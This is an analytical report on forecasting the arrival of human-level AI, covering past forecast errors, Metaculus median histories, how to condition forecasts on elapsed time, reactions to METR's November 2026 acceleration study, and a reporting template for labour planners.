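The scenario *AI 2027* described very rapid progress, ending in superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With more data in July 2026, they raised the estimate to about 75%. At those rates, developments that the scenario placed a year after its start would take 16 to 18 months. The scenario described what its writers thought was the most likely course of events, so a slower pace doesn't by itself show that their full range of dates was wrong. They also underestimated revenue. They had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Todd puts Anthropic's revenue then at about $65 billion.

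Heads of AI companies were also somewhat too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised to deliver within six months took six to 18 months.

Across these studies, forecasters have lately underestimated the speed of change in written tests, coding, mathematics and company revenue, but have overestimated it in games, robotics and public reaction. A labour ministry should therefore correct forecasts about office work differently from forecasts about physical work such as house wiring.

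### Should the HLMI dates move earlier?

The errors since 2022 are large, and those in mathematics, coding and revenue are mostly underestimates. Revenue is especially useful evidence because it measures what customers pay for and can't rise just because a developer trained a model for a particular test. Even forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 underestimated revenue. The 2022 survey gives another reason for a correction, because if researchers didn't know what systems could already do, they estimated the date of HLMI from too low a starting point.

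A system can get a perfect score on benchmarks like RE-Bench and still be far from doing every job. Epoch AI describes the RE-Bench tasks as clean, with quick feedback and little happening in parallel, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code. Some forecasters expect fast progress on benchmarks but a late HLMI date, and these expectations are consistent.

The many misses may also reflect a single error. Astral Codex Ten reports that some forecasting experts see no special problem with predicting AI progress, because AI capabilities tend to advance together. A forecaster who underestimates the overall pace for four years will miss on every benchmark because of that one mistake. If the pace then returns to normal, a correction based on those four years will make the next forecasts worse.

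A correction also risks counting the same evidence twice. ESPAI's forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, so researchers have already responded to much of what surprised them. Alexander adds that forecasters have usually thought about their own biases, and that a reader who adjusts their figures replaces hundreds of considered guesses with one quick one.

The size of the correction would also be arbitrary. Dividing the 2016 respondents' predicted waits by 1.5 made their forecasts clearly worse. In 2022 the same correction would have barely helped, shortening a predicted wait of five years to 3.3 when the actual wait was three months. No single factor suits both rounds. Both rounds also concerned milestones a few years away, and Levermore found no evidence on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones.

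We think the case against a fixed correction is stronger, but the errors still justify testing a plan against earlier dates. The table uses the lognormal curve fitted earlier to the 2023 ESPAI answers, with the probability on dates before October 2026 removed.

| Assumption about the waits | Chance of HLMI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer than researchers said | 20% |
| As researchers said | 28% |
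| Divided by 1.5 | 37% |

If a ministry would make the same decision at 28% and at 37%, it doesn't need to decide which figure is right. We would more readily correct forecasts of benchmarks and time horizons that resolve within a year or two, by giving more weight to the recent trend than LEAP's panelists did.

### AI systems as forecasters

On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth in the cup, a seasonal contest in which hundreds of entrants forecast a wide range of events. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly renewed set of questions.

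Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, likens tournament wins to exhibition results and warns that these wins are not strict head-to-head tests. The winner among hundreds of entrants has usually been lucky as well as skilled.

Metaculus compares AI forecasters (bots) with a team of its Pro Forecasters, people it selects for their skill. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in the summer, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the Pros had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten Pros still finished above every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, losing to the Pros by about 12 points.

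In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its Pros by mid-2027. That looks plausible, but a tie between the bots and the Pros shows only that the contest was too small or too noisy to find a difference.

These contests use questions that resolve within months. AI systems have a large advantage on such questions because they can read far more than a person can and check how often similar events have happened. Those abilities help less with HLMI, which has no earlier cases to count. The best evidence that forecasting skill holds up for more distant events covers less than a year. A 2015 study found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. According to Astral Codex Ten, one study has looked at forecasts 25 years ahead, but it included only human forecasters.

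AI forecasters have also done badly at predicting AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance of an AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Asking an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't fix this. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute said that the forecaster then raises all of its estimates about AI without working out what the assumption implies.

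Researchers may eventually be able to test long-range forecasting skill without waiting decades. They could train an AI only on text from before a certain year, ask it about the following 25 years, and score its answers. The main difficulty would be keeping later information out of the training text. Companies already do something similar over shorter periods by giving their systems snapshots of old data and asking about events whose outcomes are known.

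For now, a planner can reasonably use an AI forecaster on questions that resolve within a year, particularly where only a few dozen people have forecast on the Metaculus question. We would not add its HLMI date to the pool as a separate source, because it was trained on the same articles and surveys that other forecasters rely on, and its forecasts of the speed of AI progress have been wrong in the same way.

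## Updating the estimate and reporting it

An AI forecast needs revising even in a month without news, because each month that passes without the milestone rules out some possible arrival dates. A planner who overlooks this will misread Metaculus's medians, which have moved both earlier and later since 2020. The calculations are our own unless we credit a source.

### Metaculus medians since 2020

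According to The Decoder, the weak AGI median was 2050 in early 2020. A year later, the blog post *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) gave it as 2036. By 2022 it was back in the 2040s. Over the following year it fell by almost 17 years, and the general AI median fell by about 26 years. The table gives later values from stored copies of the question pages.

| Date of forecast | Weak AGI median | General AI median | Source |
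|---|---|---|---|
| About 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 | Metaculus, Metaculus |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| March 2, 2025 | October 2026 | – | Metaculus |
| July 18, 2025 | May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 | Metaculus, Metaculus |
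| November 17, 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| March 15, 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| July 26, 2026 | August 2028 | – | Metaculus |
| October 26, 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

The last row comes from the question list that was from either July 26 or October 26. October is much more likely, because a separate copy from July 26 shows August 23, 2028, for the weak AGI question. If so, the median moved almost a year earlier in three months.

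Both medians moved later during 2025. Between March and November, the weak AGI median moved from October 2026 to October 2027. Most or all of such a move can come from time passing without weak AGI arriving, so it doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters lost confidence in AI progress.

### How waiting moves a median

The forecasters in the hotel robot example gave a 25% chance of success by the end of 2030 and a median of 2034. If 2030 ends with no such robot, they must remove the 25% they had placed on dates up to then and rescale the other 75% to total 100%. Half of the remaining probability lies before 2038, so the median moves from 2034 to 2038, even though the forecasters have learned only that the robot hasn't arrived yet.

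In general, if the milestone has not happened by date s, the probability that it happens by a later date t is

P(T ≤ t | T > s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

The new median is the date m at which the old curve reaches halfway between F(s) and 1:

F(m) = (1 + F(s)) / 2

We applied this to the weak AGI question. On August 31, 2025, the Metaculus forecast had a lower quartile of January 9, 2026, a median of April 19, 2027, and an upper quartile of June 5, 2030. We assume nothing had met the criteria by July 26, 2026.

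1. July 26, 2026, comes 198 days into the 465 days between the lower quartile and the median. A straight line between them gives F(s) = 25% + 25% × 198/465, or about 35.6%.
2. The new median is the date at which the old curve reaches (1 + 0.356)/2, or about 67.8%.
3. That point is 71% of the way from the old median to the upper quartile, which is about July 12, 2029.

The passage of time alone should therefore have moved the median 27 months later. On July 26, 2026, the median was August 23, 2028, only 16 months later than the earlier median. The simplest interpretation is that the progress forecasters saw in those eleven months offset almost eleven months of the expected delay.

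With the same method, adjusting Metaculus's quartiles of March 2, 2025 only for the time that passed without the event gives a mid-November median of April 2028. The actual median was October 2027. Forecasters moved their date later, but by less than the passage of time alone would have moved it, so they seem to have become slightly more optimistic about the speed of progress.

### What the comparison leaves out

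Using straight lines makes little difference to the implied date. A curve with a lognormal shape on each side of the median gives May 2029 instead of July, which is still well after the actual date.

Stale forecasts are a more serious problem. If nobody had updated their forecast since August 2025, the median would have stayed at April 2027. If some users conditioned properly and others did nothing, the combined median would fall between April 2027 and July 2029, as it did. Stale forecasts can therefore have the same effect on the median as good news. The lower quartile noted earlier, which is already in the past, is one sign of stale forecasts, but measuring how many there are would require the individual forecasts.

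Some of the probability may have been on dates that had already passed at the start. If a tenth of it was on dates before August 31, 2025, the correct median that day was December 2027, and the next eleven months of waiting account for 19 months of the median's movement rather than 27.

The median could also have moved because different people were answering. The question had 1,674 forecasters in August 2025 and about 1,800 a year later. Under the old weighting formula, the 130 or so newcomers would have about four-fifths of the total weight if they were the last to forecast.

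Finally, the formula assumes that we know the milestone hasn't happened. A system may be able to pass the tests before anyone runs them, and Metaculus can resolve the question to the date of an earlier announcement. A planner who saw a 10% chance of that would keep 10% of the probability on past dates, which makes the implied median six months earlier, moving it from July 2029 to January 2029.

For the general AI question, the result of this comparison can depend on the starting date. If we update the Metaculus copy of February 2025 only for the fact that general AI had not arrived by August, the median becomes about mid-2031. The actual August median was July 2032, which would suggest that forecasters had become more pessimistic. But the same calculation from the December 2024 copy gives about mid-2033, which would suggest that they had become more optimistic. (Both calculations spread the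 first quarter of the probability evenly between the date of the copy and its lower quartile.) We would trust a change in opinion only if it appears from several starting dates.

### Using a survey that is two years old

The planner has to update the answers that researchers gave to the latest ESPAI in December 2024, because the researchers, unlike Metaculus users, cannot revise them.

The first step is to condition on HLMI not having arrived since the survey. The 2024 median for HLMI was 2042, 18 years after the survey. We assumed a lognormal curve as wide as the one fitted to the 2023 round and treated each year as the end of that year. That curve put about 6% of the probability on the first two years. Removing that share and rescaling the rest moves the median to 2044 and gives a 35% chance of HLMI by the end of 2036.

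Sliding the whole curve forward is not a reliable substitute for conditioning. It assumes that researchers who said "18 years" in 2024 would say "18 years" now. Sliding also gives 2044, but only because the curve is so wide. The two methods already differ on the near future, where sliding gives a 6% chance by the end of 2028 and conditioning gives 9%. They differ much more for a narrow forecast. If a 2024 forecast had centred a milestone on 2030 with a standard deviation of two years, conditioning at the end of 2026 would move the median by about three weeks, whereas sliding would move it to 2032.

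Researchers' median date for HLMI moved earlier in every new round of ESPAI. These revisions contradict the assumption behind sliding, that two years of work brought the milestone no closer.

Conditioning uses only the fact that HLMI hasn't arrived and leaves out everything else that has happened since December 2024, so the planner should also widen the estimate. As a rough guide to how much, the remaining wait was 5% shorter in 2022 than the previous round's date implied, 33% shorter in 2023 and 22% shorter in 2024. If the missed evidence could change the wait by about a quarter in either direction, the chance of HLMI by the end of 2036 could be from 28% to 42%.

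All three changes shortened the expected wait, and since 2024 AI has progressed faster than many forecasts predicted, so a planner may well expect the next round of forecasts to give an even earlier date. If so, the planner should include the expected change in the estimate now and give more weight to the upper end of that range.

### The revisions of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the study discussed in the first section. It reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the study's main figure: since October 2025, scores on a combined benchmark index had been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster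 growth in training compute was not the cause.

Five days later, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. It had already been updating regularly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August made the group's forecasts only slightly shorter. The November revision was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones:

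- A superhuman AI researcher, which a company would prefer, working alone, to a team of the best human researchers with no AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds before 2029. All the forecasters now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown.
- An AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which could automate all white-collar work. Their probabilities for its arrival before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

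They calculated from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the model's simulated futures that matched the new evidence, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

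Filtering simulated paths is the same operation as removing past dates from a curve, but it becomes less reliable as the evidence gets more surprising. When fewer than one path in 25 remains, those that remain share whatever unusual settings produced the speed-up, and the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault and reached no strong conclusion. They also published quickly and warned of possible errors. We therefore give the February date less weight than the direction of the change.

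Other readers of the report drew different conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she called this a naive extrapolation. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separated two questions that a single date combines. He updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards the view that this automation would then accelerate itself until it produced superintelligence. More research labour had doubled the pace without causing a shortage of computing power for experiments, though a shortage could still appear later.

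### The case that people over-reacted

Tadepalli (2026, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*) at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but by November 22 he thought people were updating too quickly.

METR's report is about AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence to arrive late think the hard part is collecting data in other fields, and the report has no evidence on that. METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company would probably give its researchers more experimental compute if they became more productive. In a model that Tadepalli cites, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI.

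Tadepalli also doubts the productivity figures. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. He calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade-off, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues, which he calculates implies a gain of only about 1.3 times.

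Data from other companies add to the doubt. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts implied. It uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, so the two companies' experiences may really differ. Mother Jones quotes another sceptic who thought the METR report "is missing too much".

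Bayes' rule shows how much depends on these objections:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | fast view) / P(evidence | slow view)

Suppose a planner gave a 10% chance to a fast view, in which AI research already largely speeds itself up. If a report like METR's had a 40% chance of appearing under that view and a 4% chance under the slow view, the planner should raise the 10% to about 53%. But if extra experimental compute could produce the same measurements, the report might have a 13% chance under the slow view, and the planner should raise the 10% only to about 25%. The 4% is borrowed from the AI Futures Project's earlier model, and the other inputs are illustrative.

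We think the report justifies clearly earlier dates for automated AI research and a smaller shift for HLMI. It gives hardly any reason to change the estimate for FAOL, which also depends on automating physical jobs. A labour ministry could give its fast scenario more weight without adopting 2027 as its central date.

### When the direction is predictable

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* plots how the medians of well-known forecasters changed. Most moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Several moved later during 2025, including those of Kokotajlo and the Metaculus community, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The post warns that good Bayesians "shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update."

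A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. If someone gives HLMI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 but is sure they will say 40% after next month's news, they already have reason to say 40%.

This rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date, but not to medians, which drift later whenever nothing happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance by 2030 and expects to lower it to 45% if the next year passes without the event. The forecaster also sees a 9% chance that the event happens within that year, which would raise the probability to 100%. The average is 0.09 × 100% + 0.91 × 45%, or about 50%. A long series of small falls is therefore normal, but a forecaster who expects the probability to rise on average is leaving evidence out of the current estimate.

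*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* makes this charge against people who revised heavily after METR's report. Anyone astonished by the 1.9 figure had probably ignored public information, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described fast internal progress, and an Anthropic document published six weeks earlier had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. But a large revision doesn't prove a mistake, because events with a 4% chance happen one time in 25. Tadepalli suspects the opposite fault and calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric".

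A planner can check whether the method reacts too slowly or too strongly to news by recording the probability for one fixed year at every revision. If the probability rises five times in a row, the method may be reacting too slowly. If it rises and then falls back each time, the method is probably over-reacting. The Metaculus history doesn't support a simple correction, since anyone who had extended the trend of 2025 would have got the direction wrong in the following autumn.

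### Two reporting failures

Adamczewski recommends reporting two points on the forecast curve and the range of opinion behind them, never just the median year. On his combined measure of full automation, for example, the middle half of experts gave chances from 25% to 100% by 2103. If there is room for only one sentence, he suggests saying that experts think full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". We find that too short, because readers can't tell that it leaves out a 20% chance of an earlier date.

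The first failure is the press coverage of ESPAI mentioned earlier, in which articles gave the HLMI date and left out the much later FAOL date. Each article may have quoted the HLMI date correctly, but its readers couldn't know that the same survey had produced such a different answer. When a source has two such answers, a report should include both or explain why it omits one.

The second failure was reporting an expected share of panelists as a probability. LEAP asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose a slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After criticism from titotal and others in November 2025, it changed the wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists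 to choose that scenario. The 23% and 28% quoted earlier as chances are also expected shares of panelists.

An expected share and a probability can be very different. A candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. In LEAP's case, a panelist could answer 23% because they are certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", which leaves no chance of a majority. Another could answer 23% because they see a 46% chance that just over half of the panel will choose it and a 54% chance that nobody will. An answer of 23% is therefore compatible with any chance of a majority from zero to about 46%, even if panelists meant it as an average.

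### A template

A forecast can fit in a few lines if each line has a fixed purpose. The table shows the template filled in for two sources. The ESPAI dates are our conditioned estimates from above.

| Item | Weak AGI question | HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | One system passes four tests, including a Turing test and a video game | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people |
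| Date of data | October 26, 2026 (probable) | Answers from December 2024; conditioned to the end of 2026 |
| 25% by | September 23, 2026 | 2033 |
| 50% by | September 3, 2027 | 2044 |
| 75% by | November 1, 2029 | 2074 |
| Range of opinion | Not available; the quartiles describe the combined forecast | In the 2023 round, the middle half gave 1% to 60% by 2048 for HLMI and FAOL combined |
| Method | Community prediction, with past dates left in | Lognormal curve with the 2024 median and the width of the 2023 round |
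| Related figure | General AI question: November 2030 | FAOL: 2098, before conditioning |

The date line already matters because the Metaculus figures in the table predate METR's November report, so they can't reflect how the community responded to it.

For each later edition, the planner should record how far the passage of time alone would have moved the median and, separately, how far the new evidence moved it from there. Setting revision dates in advance, for example once a quarter, also helps keep the planner from revising the estimate just because of an alarming week. A major report can justify an extra revision, but the planner should then apply the same steps and note what prompted it.
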